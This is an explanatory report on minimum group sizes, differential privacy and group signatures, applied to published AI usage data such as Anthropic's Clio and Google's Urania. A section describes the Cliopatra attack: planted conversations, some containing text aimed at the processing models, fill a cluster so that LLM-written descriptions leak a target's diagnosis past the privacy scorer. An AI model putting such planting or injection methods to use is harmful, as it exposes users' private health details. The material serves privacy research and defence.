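Dora loses her protection if the provider publishes a second table. Suppose some readers don't need locations, so the provider gives them the same records with ages in 15-year bands and no postcodes. The 20–34 band holds four people, three who asked about gambling debt and one who asked about divorce. The 35–49 band holds the other five. This table has k = 4, so on its own it is safer than the first. But anyone who knows Dora's age and rough location can compare her groups in the two tables and see that divorce is the only topic in both. Sweeney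 described this attack in 2002 and recommended either deriving each new release from the previous one or treating everything already published as a quasi-identifier.

Data that is k-anonymous each week can still single out a device when several weeks are combined. In 2021 Google tested a system that assigned each web browser to one of 33,872 groups of people with similar habits, each with at least 2,000 members, and showed advertisers only the group. A group number provides up to 15 bits of information, nearly half of what it takes to single out one person in the world. According to PPC Land's *k-anonymity*, the MIT researchers Alex Berke and Dan Calacci later found that each week's groups were k-anonymous but the sequence of groups was not. After three weeks, more than half of the devices in their sample had a unique sequence, and after four weeks more than 95% did.

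Making each set of quasi-identifiers k-anonymous separately doesn't guarantee that their combination is k-anonymous. Harvard and MIT protected 17 sets separately when they published records of 476,532 students on EdX, their online learning platform, with k = 5. One set was the list of courses a student had joined, and each of the others combined gender, birth year and country with activity in one course. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) combined the sets and found that 7.1% of the students were unique. Some of them had left details blank and might not be unique if those were filled in, but 9,125 students (1.9%) were unique whatever the missing details were.

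Cohen then searched LinkedIn for 135 students who could be singled out by their course certificates and at most one personal detail. The search found three, with an estimated 90–95% chance that each match was right. The EdX records disclosed that all three had joined a course and not finished it. Cohen attributes the attack's limited success to gaps in the raw data, not to k-anonymity.

### l-diversity and t-closeness

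Researchers proposed l-diversity in 2006 to deal with groups like Asha's. In its simplest form, it requires every group to contain at least l different sensitive values. The provider could reach l = 3 by merging the first two groups into one group of six people aged 20–39. Asha's neighbour would then see three users who asked about gambling debt and three who asked about other things, so if he guessed that Asha had asked about gambling debt, he would still have an even chance of being right.

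The group in their forties has three different topics, so it already meets the l-diversity requirement. But all three are serious illnesses, so anyone who can place Hana in the group learns that she asked about a serious illness. l-diversity requires a minimum number of different values, however similar they are.

t-closeness followed in 2007 and compares each group with the table as a whole. The mix of sensitive values in a group may differ from the overall mix by no more than a distance t. If all topics count as equally different from one another, the distance is the share of a group that would have to change topic to match the whole table. Gambling debt accounts for a third of all users but everyone in Asha's group, so her group's distance is two-thirds. For the merged group of six it is one-third.

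With t set at 0.4 and at least three records per group, all nine records have to go in one group. That protects Asha, but the table no longer shows how topics vary with age or place, which was presumably the reason to publish it. A publisher with thousands of rows has more ways to group them, though a smaller t still means that each group reveals less about how it differs from everyone else. Neither repair limits what an observer can learn by combining releases.

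### Recovering detail that coarsening removed

Defenders of k-anonymity can answer most of these attacks by treating every column as a quasi-identifier, including the sensitive one. Rows in a group are then identical, so an attacker can't single one out by its topic. L-diversity and t-closeness also reduce to k-anonymity in this case. Cohen showed that even this strict version can fail under an attack called downcoding.

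To keep a table useful, good software removes no more detail than k-anonymity requires, and an observer can use this to infer hidden values. Suppose a table with k = 2 records whether people are old and whether they are rich, and exactly two rows say "old", both with wealth hidden. If both people were rich, the software could have published "rich" in both rows without breaking 2-anonymity. If neither were, it could have published "not rich" in both. So one is rich and the other is not. The observer can fill in one row each way to get a table that is accurate, more detailed and no longer 2-anonymous.

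Cohen proved that there are datasets for which an observer can recover hidden detail from the output of any software that coarsens data along fixed steps (such as city, then country) and never coarsens more than k-anonymity requires. In one construction, with data that fall into natural clusters, the observer recovers detail in at least three-eighths of the columns for a fixed share of the records, and almost never fails when the table is large. In a more artificial construction, the observer recovers every value in the table with a probability as close to certainty as desired. Given enough columns, that attack works even if k equals the number of records, its largest possible value.

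These proofs show that vulnerable datasets exist, and they assume the observer knows how the data are distributed. Cohen did not test the attack on real software and knew of no free package guaranteed to coarsen data as little as possible. The result refutes the general claim that k-anonymity protects people if every column is treated as potentially identifying, but it does not show that ordinary published tables can be reversed.

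### Differential privacy

Anyone can check whether a table is k-anonymous without knowing how the publisher made it. However, a table that passes can still reveal private information through the choice of table. Suppose the provider has a secret rule to publish a table with ten-year bands if Asha asked about gambling debt, and one with 15-year bands otherwise. Both tables are k-anonymous with k of at least 3, but anyone who learns the rule can tell from the published table whether she asked about gambling debt.

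Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a condition on the process instead. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them also contains one extra person's records. A process M that involves some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

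A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With ε = 1.1, e^ε is about 3, so adding or removing Asha's records changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of about three. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that her records were in the data can become at most about 75% sure, and one who started at 1% can reach at most about 3%. These limits hold whatever else the observer knows about her.

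The secret rule about age bands would fail the condition, since Asha's record alone determines which table appears. Differential privacy also handles repeated publication better, because the combined ε is at most the sum of the separate values. Ten releases with ε = 0.11 each have a combined ε of at most 1.1. There is no such rule for k. Dora's two tables had k = 3 and k = 4, but together they left only one possible topic.

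Differential privacy makes published counts less accurate, which matters most for rare events. The usual method adds random noise to each count. If each person can change a count by at most one, noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.1, a published count is off by 10 on average. That makes no practical difference to a count of 30,000, but a count of 3 could appear as 15 or as a negative number, and readers could not tell whether three people had asked about a topic or nobody had.

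Topics that the publisher did not list in advance are harder still. If a topic appears in the results only because one person asked about it, its presence gives that person away. The publisher therefore has to leave out any topic whose noisy count falls below a cut-off. Suppose each person counts towards one topic, and the publisher accepts a one-in-a-million chance that a topic with a single user gets through. The cut-off is then

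$$1+\frac{\ln 500{,}000}{\varepsilon}$$

or about 14 users for ε = 1 and 132 for ε = 0.1. A new kind of fraud that ten people had tried would almost never appear in the published results at either setting, although the provider could still see it in its own records. Better engineering can reduce the loss but not remove it, since a process whose results barely depend on any one person cannot reliably report what only one person did.

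### Minimum group sizes in practice

No theorem gives the right value of k, and PPC Land notes that publishers usually set it by policy. The figures below range from five to more than 20,000, partly because they are counts of different things.

| Rule | Minimum | What it counts | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdX student records | 5 students | People with the same quasi-identifiers | One-off release |
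| US Medicare and Medicaid statistics | 11 people | People behind a published figure | In force |
| Google's Ads Data Hub | About 50 users, or 20 with added noise | Users behind a row of a report | In use |
| Advertisements in Chrome | 10 users, with 50 planned | Users shown the same advertisement in 30 days | Abandoned |
| Search data Google must share in the EU | 1,000 signed-in users | Users with the same region, device type and language | Binding, with sharing possible from early 2027 |
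| US health records | More than 20,000 residents | People living in a postcode area | In force |

The smallest figures come from statisticians' rules of thumb. EdX chose five because the US Department of Education had said that statisticians consider three the absolute minimum and that publishers may use five or ten to reduce the risk further. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, bars users of its data from publishing any count from one to ten, to keep readers from recognising patients. It also bars figures that would let a reader work out such a count by subtraction.

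The 20,000-person rule comes from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. One way to publish health records under HIPAA is to remove a fixed list of details, including most of the postcode. A publisher may keep the first three digits only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents. When the US health department wrote the rule in 2000, it relied on Census Bureau studies suggesting that 20,000 was enough for files with about six demographic variables. But a patient's anonymity set can be much smaller than 20,000, because publishers may also keep sex and, for patients under 90, year of birth. An area of 20,000 people has only about 125 residents of a given sex and birth year, and an occupation or a rare diagnosis would shrink that group further.

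Chrome's minimum was meant to stop advertisers from targeting individuals, and Hamilton (2024) said in *PSA* that the check "limits the ability of advertisers to target specific users". An advertisement written for one person can identify that person when they click on it, so Chrome would show an advertisement in its automated auctions only if enough other people had seen it. Google planned to start with a minimum of 10 users over 30 days and raise it to 50 once it began removing third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. It did not explain why it chose 50. Critics pointed out that an advertiser with more than k accounts of its own could reach the minimum without any other people, much as decoys can enlarge a batch of prompts without adding any people.

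The increase to 50 never happened. In mid-2024 Google decided to keep third-party cookies, and Hamilton reported in November 2025 that the check had never covered more than 20% of the stable version of Chrome. By then Chavez had announced the end of the whole auction system, citing low adoption (*Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, 2025). Chrome scheduled the system's removal for July 2026, according to *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026).

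The EU's figure of 1,000 is the most recent and the most fully argued. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share search data with smaller search engines and AI chatbots. Under its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must first remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times, then delete searches that contain rare terms, and then make sure that each remaining record shares its location, device type and language with at least 1,000 users. A term counts as rare if fewer than 50 people searched for it in a year.

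An earlier draft used smaller areas. Google said its own testers had re-identified users under that draft in less than two hours. According to PPC Land, Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid for advice, says the test did not account for the contracts that would bind the recipients, but that it led to the larger areas and higher threshold. The Commission may still amend the method.

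The group of 1,000 covers only location, device and language, so the rule about rare terms has to protect the text of a search. But a search made of common words can still be unusual as a whole, which is why rival search engines want it and why it could identify the person who made it.

A high threshold excludes a smaller share of the data on a large service than on a small one. Tech Policy Press' *A counterproposal to Google's approach to anonymizing search data* proposed a similar method, also with a threshold of 1,000. The method would have excluded just under 10% of English-language searches on DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, but only an estimated 2% on Google.

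### The European test for anonymous data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous data, so companies have a reason to present a minimum group size as proof of anonymity. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for comment until October. Under the draft, data are personal if they relate to someone an observer could distinguish from other people by means the observer is reasonably likely to use.

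The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025 that the same dataset may be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*). A provider's published table might therefore be anonymous for its readers while the conversations behind it remain personal data for the provider.

The draft tests data against three criteria, and data that meet all of them count as anonymous. The nine invented users show how they differ from k-anonymity:

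- **No record isolation** means that no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. The 3-anonymous table fails, because only one row combines an age of 30–39, a postcode in 21xx and divorce. k-anonymity ignored the topic when it counted Dora's group, but this criterion does not.
- **No linkage** means that nobody can connect a record to information about the same person in another dataset. Dora's second table is a problem here, and so is any outside list that includes her age, postcode and something about her marriage.
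- **No inference** means that nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect them and that general knowledge would not reveal. Asha's group meets the first criterion, since its three rows are identical, but fails this one, because placing her in the group reveals her gambling debt.

The draft suggests testing whether an inference depends on someone's data by producing the results with and without that person's records and checking whether the inference can still be made. Differential privacy limits how much those two results can differ. Data that fail a criterion may still be anonymous, but the publisher must then examine whether anyone could actually be identified.

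Publishers must consider what an observer is "reasonably likely" to do. They may disregard methods that are impossible, that take disproportionate effort or that the law effectively prevents. They must still consider a method that the observer lacks the skill to use if the observer could hire someone who has it. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal ban, and the EDPB warns against relying on an observer's lack of motive. Depending on the case, the relevant observers may include neighbours, journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. In the draft, the EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, as the experiments on forum posts and interviews found.

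The draft's criteria don't specify a minimum group size. The first criterion implies a group of at least two people, but only if every value in a record counts. Beyond that, the EDPB asks how many details the data contain about each person, how precise they are and how much outside information is available for comparison. The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant for everyone in the dataset, so a large average group does not make up for one exposed person.

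In one of the draft's examples, a media company wants to give a local authority information that identifies people only if it is combined with files on the company's own servers. The authority cannot lawfully obtain those files, so the information is anonymous for the authority. But the servers have outdated security, and hackers who intercepted the information could probably steal the files too, so it is not anonymous for them. The company decides to upgrade its security and then repeat the test, without changing the data.

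## Do minimum group sizes protect people in published AI usage data?

A minimum group size is easy to apply to a table, because the publisher can count how many rows share the same values. AI providers also publish text, such as short descriptions of what people use a service for, which a model writes after processing their conversations. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, is the best-documented system of this kind. It leaves out small groups, and researchers have tested whether that is enough to protect privacy.

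### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how the system works. Suppose the nurse who asked about a sedative also mentioned her ward and her hospital, and that Clio's random sample includes her conversation. It then goes through six steps:

1. A small model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions limit each answer to two sentences and forbid names, locations and other proper nouns. The nurse's answer might be that the user asked how long a sedative stays detectable in blood.
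2. An embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and an algorithm puts answers with similar numbers into the same cluster.
3. The system drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 randomly chosen answers from each remaining cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It then writes a title and a two-sentence description of what sets the cluster apart, again under instructions to leave out private details.
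5. Another model scores each description for privacy, and the system removes those that contain private information.
6. A model sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.

Analysts then see titles, descriptions and counts, but not conversations. The minimum applies at step 3 and must cover people as well as conversations. If the system counted only conversations, someone who had discussed a rare illness with Claude 300 times could form a cluster alone.

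A minimum group size does not make Clio k-anonymous, because it sets how many accounts a cluster must contain, not how many accounts each phrase in the cluster's description must apply to. A description could include a detail that came from only one of the 50 answers the model read. Tamkin and colleagues write that such rich text makes formal guarantees like k-anonymity and differential privacy difficult to apply. Instead, they use several imperfect safeguards in a row and test the result.

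The main test used a model to score text from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the text could single out a person or small group, 2 that it could identify a particular organisation or community, and 3 that it might narrow the search to a few thousand people. Scores of 3 and above were acceptable. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% scored 1 or 2 in raw form and about 1.5% did after the first step. Almost all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower.

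This result is stronger evidence about explicit identifiers than about other clues. To check the scoring model, the researchers inserted invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless descriptions. The model classified 98% of 1,237 examples correctly. But it scores each text without considering what an observer already knows, and ordinary phrases were enough to identify some of the professionals in Anthropic's published interviews.

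The test was also small. Its 5,000 conversations would make only about 50 clusters if clusters average 100 conversations, as the paper assumes when it estimates costs. Even if 3% of all descriptions identified someone, a sample of 50 would include none of those about one time in five.

### What the minimum counts

Neither the Clio paper nor the technical appendix that Anthropic published in 2026 gives the minimum group size. The paper also omits the number of clusters, because people could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. That reason is sensible, but without these numbers users can't tell how large a group they are in.

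Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a related report on how people use Claude at work. According to Baselight, a data website that hosts a copy, the index includes only countries with at least 200 conversations and US states with at least 100. These thresholds are separate from the minimum size for a cluster. They also count conversations, so a state's 100 could come from far fewer people.

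Readers can sometimes work out a hidden count. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organisation. The US rule for Medicare statistics is stricter on this point.

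### Safety runs drop the minimum

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse. Tamkin and colleagues write that these safety runs skip both the minimum sizes and the privacy scoring, and that staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic tells users the same in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, and adds that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. A nurse in a cluster of 10,000 may therefore be well hidden from the public but have an anonymity set of one against those staff.

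Linking clusters to accounts has helped Anthropic find abuse that was not visible in single conversations. In one case, many accounts were used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed it. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In a third, several accounts with heavy traffic were being used to resell access to Claude.

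These cases also show that counting accounts is a poor way to count people. A research run would count the keyword network as many users, although the accounts were acting together, and a reseller's account as one user, although many people may have been using it.

Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster. Designated staff first read conversations that its systems have flagged. Some of these come from honest users. Using Clio, Anthropic found that its automatic classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, questions about network security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

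Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio finds only behaviour that recurs in many conversations, so it would miss a one-off misuse, however serious. Removing the minimum group size would not solve this. A lone request for help with a pathogen would probably join a cluster of lawful biology questions. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, it would have a 5% chance of being among the 50 that the model reads to describe the cluster. Anthropic has to catch such requests with tools that check conversations one at a time.

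Research runs can also lead to enforcement. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), when a research run turns up violations, the company passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team for review. The published description may identify nobody, but it can draw the attention of people who can find the accounts.

### Filling a group with planted accounts

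If one operator can run many accounts, a minimum number of accounts does not guarantee a minimum number of people. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this weakness.

Suppose the minimum is 50, and an observer wants to learn about one user's conversation. The observer creates accounts and has 49 conversations similar to it. If all 50 are placed in the same cluster, the cluster is large enough to publish. But the observer wrote 49 of them, so anything else in the description must be about the target, whose anonymity set is one. If the target's conversation is placed in a different cluster, the planted cluster has only 49 members and the system drops it, so the observer also learns something from whether the cluster is published.

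Chrome's minimum for advertisements had the same weakness.

The researchers tested the attack on a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, with a minimum group size of 50 that they chose. They used random conversations from the public WildChat collection and added 100 invented medical chats as targets. Each target chat gave a person's age, sex, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the age, the sex and one symptom, and tried to identify the disease from a list of possible ones using the published descriptions. The planted chats also contained text meant to influence the models that process them.

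With Claude models and 1,000 WildChat chats, the attacker identified the disease of 39% of the targets. A model that guessed from age, sex and symptom alone was right for 22%, so the published descriptions added 17 percentage points. With three other families of models, the attacker succeeded for 42% to 81% of the targets. The rate was probably lower with Claude partly because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude.

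A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer only when a description clearly matched the target. In these tests the attacker knew five symptoms, and every answer with Claude models was correct:

| Chats in the sample | Targets whose disease the attacker recovered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

Larger samples made the attack harder. The researchers kept the average cluster at 50 chats, so a larger sample had more and narrower clusters, and the planted chats landed in the target's cluster less often. The last row represents about two people out of 100, so the exact rate is uncertain. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few disclosures made with certainty are a serious breach, because a privacy system should protect every user, not only the typical one. That is the right standard for someone whose diagnosis leaks, but the falling rate still matters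 for estimating how many people are at risk.

Across the four model families, 163 descriptions gave away a target's disease, and Clio's privacy scoring model rated none of them unacceptable. More than half received the top score. The model's reasons included that age and sex are common demographic details and that the descriptions contained no names. Each of those details is common, but together they were enough to recognise the target.

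The researchers ran these tests on their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, and the copy lacked the human review Anthropic uses before sharing data with outsiders. They reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was and listed improvements it was exploring, including better filtering.

### The 2026 audit

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a pilot in which outside researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude use. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only clusters and counts, and Anthropic staff read every cluster description first.

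Anthropic then gave the clusters to a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 of Claude credits and a document listing the attacks the system should withstand. After two weeks, the Imperial team had not re-identified anyone, but it had linked one cluster to a popular open-source program because the cluster's description repeated some of the program's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the program, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users "substantially" and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

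Anthropic's threat model uses the three criteria in the EU's draft guidelines on anonymisation. It assumes a capable outsider who uses public information and the best available AI models. It covers harms including linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about someone, exposing a small group such as a local congregation, and revealing a company's unannounced plans.

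Anthropic does not say how small a group must be before an attack counts as successful. An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person, and the acceptable number depends on how sensitive the information is. Anthropic says that narrowing a cluster about swimming to twenty real people matters much less than narrowing a cluster about ending a relationship to the same twenty.

This is a better principle than a fixed number, but the system does not appear to follow it. The appendix describes one rule for dropping small clusters, with no higher minimum for sensitive topics. Human reviewers can partly make up for this if they notice which clusters need a higher minimum.

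The threat model also covers people who combine several studies, as Dora's colleague could with two tables. Anthropic says this would not work because each study has its own random sample and time window. A person who appears in one study will usually be absent from the next. Anthropic would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. Its Economic Index has already moved partway in this direction. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* describes a system that samples conversations every day and links survey answers to usage data.

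### Is planting practical?

Anthropic considered whether an attacker could plant conversations and judged this "possible, but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the ...". The attacker would not know what a study will ask and would learn its dates only after it was over. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in a random sample of a very large amount of traffic, fall into the same cluster, and pass automated and human review. Even then, the attacker would see only a few general descriptions.

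Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument, because outside researchers know what their studies will ask, and they or their acquaintances could plant conversations at the right time. Anthropic's threat model considers an outsider who plants conversations and a researcher who designs a malicious study, but not someone who does both. Annamalai and colleagues also say that malicious actors reportedly already insert very large numbers of conversations, citing Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. They think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today.

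Neither the attack nor the audit settles whether minimum group sizes protect people. The Imperial team examined finished clusters, and there is no sign that anyone had planted conversations in the studies behind them. A clean result suggests that ordinary clusters rarely expose people, but it does not show what would happen if someone deliberately filled a group with planted conversations.

Random sampling is probably Anthropic's strongest defence. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample must insert about 49,000, which a determined group could do. But the target's conversation also has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, however many the attacker plants, so an attack on one particular conversation would nearly always fail. Attackers have better odds if they do not care whom they expose, or if the target talks to Claude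 about the same illness every day.

Raising the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000 means an attacker must plant about 20 times as many conversations to reach it. It also makes the model that writes the description less likely to read the target's answer. If the model still reads 50 answers per cluster, the chance falls from certainty to 1 in 20. But a minimum of 1,000 also removes every topic that fewer than 1,000 people raised, and planted accounts still count toward the minimum.

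### What other companies publish

OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT gave readers less text to search for clues to users' identities. A filter removed personal details from more than a million conversations, and models then sorted them into fixed categories. Harvard's D3 Institute says that for the parts on employment and demographics, an outside company held the data and let the researchers run only aggregated queries that it had approved in advance. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* says that these queries returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

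With fixed categories, no model writes a description that could repeat what someone said. Annamalai and colleagues agree that this makes an attacker unlikely to extract free text. But they note that the study used five sets of labels, one with as many as 333 categories, so an unusual combination of labels could still point to a rare conversation. Planted accounts could also fill a group of 100, just as they could a group of 50. An attacker could then compare results, or look for groups in which everyone has the same sensitive label, like Asha's.

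Microsoft's study of health conversations seems closer to Clio. Software removes personal details, then models summarise the conversations, cluster them and name the clusters. Microsoft says the summaries do not reproduce users' words, but it does not explain how it ensures this.

Google has used its ATLAS system to study 15 million conversations. ATLAS also removes personal details and then summarises what remains. Annamalai and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries were free text or fixed labels. They did not attack any of these three systems, so their comments are about design rather than a demonstrated leak.

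### Limiting what one conversation can change

In *Urania*, Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) changed the steps of a Clio-like system so that the whole process satisfies differential privacy. This guarantee limits how much any one conversation can change the published summaries, and it does not depend on counting people correctly.

As in Clio, a model first summarises each conversation and turns the summary into numbers. Urania then adds random noise at three points:

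- The clustering algorithm adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters.
- The system adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold.
- A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation, all from a list of about 200 prepared in advance. The system counts how often each keyword appears in the cluster and adds noise to the counts.

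Another model then writes the cluster's summary from the most frequent keywords, without access to the conversations, so it cannot repeat them. If the nurse mentioned an unusual drug, its name could reach the summary only if it was on the list and enough other conversations, or the noise, made it one of the most frequent keywords.

This guarantee holds whatever else is in the data, so planted conversations do not weaken it. Even if an observer wrote all the other conversations in a cluster, the noise still limits what they can learn about the remaining one.

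The cost is detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared the summaries with those of a simplified Clio. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. Adding up the noise settings for each step, including the keyword list, gives the combined ε, where a smaller figure means more privacy:

| Researchers' name for the setting | Combined ε | Topics found | Clusters |
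|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | – | 91% | – |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | about 3,700 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | about 3,300 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | – |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | about 300 |

Even the strictest of these settings, ε = 5, gives a weak formal guarantee, because it allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of nearly 150. Much of the loss comes from the clustering, where noise moves some centres so far from the data that no conversations are assigned to them. The researchers could not tell which kinds of topic disappeared. Urania's remaining summaries were no worse than the simplified Clio's. A model that compared the two preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time, although both scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately.

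Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, with settings looser than they would recommend in practice. With Claude models, every answer the cautious attack gave against Clio was correct, compared with 48% against Urania at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50. With one other model family, its answers against Urania were still all correct at ε = 50. The three attackers recommend differential privacy, and one of them, Peter Kairouz, helped develop Urania, but the comparison does support their recommendation. *SHIP* (2026), a newer method for the same task, uses Urania as one of five baselines and leaves out most other systems because they do not guarantee differential privacy.

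Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. It reports about 800 clusters, with titles as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". The combined ε was at most 0.04, so an observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular conversation was in the data could become at most 51% sure.

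That is far stricter than the settings in the first Urania tests, and random sampling probably explains much of the difference. If a process with ε = 5 runs on a random sample of one in 3,600 conversations, its overall ε is only about 0.04, because the observer cannot know whether a given conversation was in the sample. Scale also helps, because the 2.1 million conversations produced about one cluster for every 2,500, and noise that would overwhelm a count of 20 barely changes a count of 2,500.

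The guarantee still protects individual conversations rather than people. Liu and colleagues call protecting all of a user's conversations an open research problem. If someone had 50 conversations eligible for the Gemini study, the combined limit for all of them would be ε = 2, and an observer who was initially 50% sure that the person was in the data could become up to 88% sure. As an extra precaution, Tucker-Ray and colleagues also left out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, but one heavy user could supply many of those 50.

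## How can a user stay anonymous and still be traced after misuse?

Minimum group sizes and added noise hide the nurse from people who read a provider's statistics, but the provider can still link every request to her account. Anonymous sign-in would hide her from the provider too, but it would also hide anyone who wants help building a weapon. Group signatures are meant to provide both privacy and accountability, because only a designated opener can trace a signature to the member who made it.

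David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Over the next decade, cryptographers added further requirements, often without defining them exactly. In 2003, *Foundations of Group Signatures*, by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, showed that two precisely defined properties imply all the others.

### Signing as one of 100,000 subscribers

Suppose an AI provider has 100,000 subscribers and asks an outside body, perhaps a consumer association, to act as opener. The scheme then has five steps:

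1. The provider creates an issuing key, which it needs to admit members, and the association creates an opening key. They publish one group public key for everybody.
2. The nurse joins by showing that she has paid, and perhaps who she is. She receives her own signing key, and the provider adds her to the membership list.
3. Her device signs each request with this key, using new random numbers every time.
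4. The provider checks the signature against the group public key. If it is valid, a subscriber signed exactly this request, and the provider answers it.
5. If a request turns out to be part of a crime, the provider sends it to the association with its signature. The association uses the opening key to find the signer's entry in the membership list.

A group signature replaces only the login. If a request arrives from the nurse's home internet address, the provider may be able to identify the nurse without the opener, so the service would also have to hide where requests come from.

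### Full anonymity and full traceability

Bellare and colleagues define each property as a game that an attacker must not be able to win.

In the anonymity game, the attacker gets every member's signing key and can ask the opener to open other signatures. The attacker picks a message and two members, one of the two is chosen at random to sign it, and the attacker has to guess which one signed. The scheme is fully anonymous if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than random guessing.

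If nobody can tell any two members apart, the signature leaves all 100,000 subscribers equally likely to be the signer, so the effective size of the set is 100,000. Bellare and colleagues also concluded that anonymity and unlinkability are technically the same property, so fifty requests from the nurse would look no different from one request each from fifty subscribers.

This guarantee doesn't cover clues in the message itself, because both members in the game would sign the same message. A group signature also doesn't stop a provider from matching new requests to conversations whose authors it already knows, as Pham and colleagues did.

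The other gap is that some members may work for the attacker. Their keys don't help them recognise someone else's signature, but they know which signatures they made. If one operator holds 99,990 of the 100,000 memberships, it can narrow the nurse's signature down to ten people.

In the traceability game, some members pool their keys and may even have stolen the opening key. They win if they produce a valid signature that the opener cannot open, or that opens to someone who isn't one of them. A scheme that prevents this also prevents framing, because nobody can make a signature that opens to the nurse without her key. If a thief takes her phone, though, the thief's requests will be traced to her.

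Traceability also depends on the issuer being honest, since a dishonest issuer could invent members and sign with their keys. A dishonest opener could ignore what the key shows and accuse the nurse. To prevent false accusations, Bellare and colleagues have the opener publish, with each name, a proof that anyone can check. *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025) models issuers and openers that may both be malicious. Krenn and colleagues note that different organisations often hold the two roles in practice.

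### Inside a signature

The construction in the 2003 paper proved that such signatures can exist but was too slow to use. *Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) presents a compact construction. Each signature contains the member's credential, encrypted so that only the opener can read it, and a proof that the encrypted credential is valid.

The scheme works with mathematical objects that a computer can easily multiply together or raise to a power. Working backwards from the result to the power is infeasible. The issuer has a secret number γ. A member's credential is a pair (A, x), where x is a random number, g is public and

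$$A = g^{1/(\gamma+x)}$$

Making such a pair requires γ, so members cannot create credentials for their friends. The opener has two secret numbers, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and publishes three values u, v and h for which

$$u^{\xi_1} = v^{\xi_2} = h$$

To sign a request, the nurse's device picks two new random numbers, α and β, and computes

$$T_1 = u^{\alpha}, \qquad T_2 = v^{\beta}, \qquad T_3 = A\,h^{\alpha+\beta}$$

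T₃ is her credential multiplied by a mask that changes with every request. The device then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider that the device knows a valid credential and that this credential is the one masked in T₃, without revealing anything else. The text of the request is an input to the proof, so nobody can attach the signature to a different request.

The opener can remove the mask without knowing α or β:

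$$\frac{T_3}{T_1^{\,\xi_1}\,T_2^{\,\xi_2}} = \frac{A\,h^{\alpha+\beta}}{h^{\alpha}\,h^{\beta}} = A$$

It then looks up A in the membership list.

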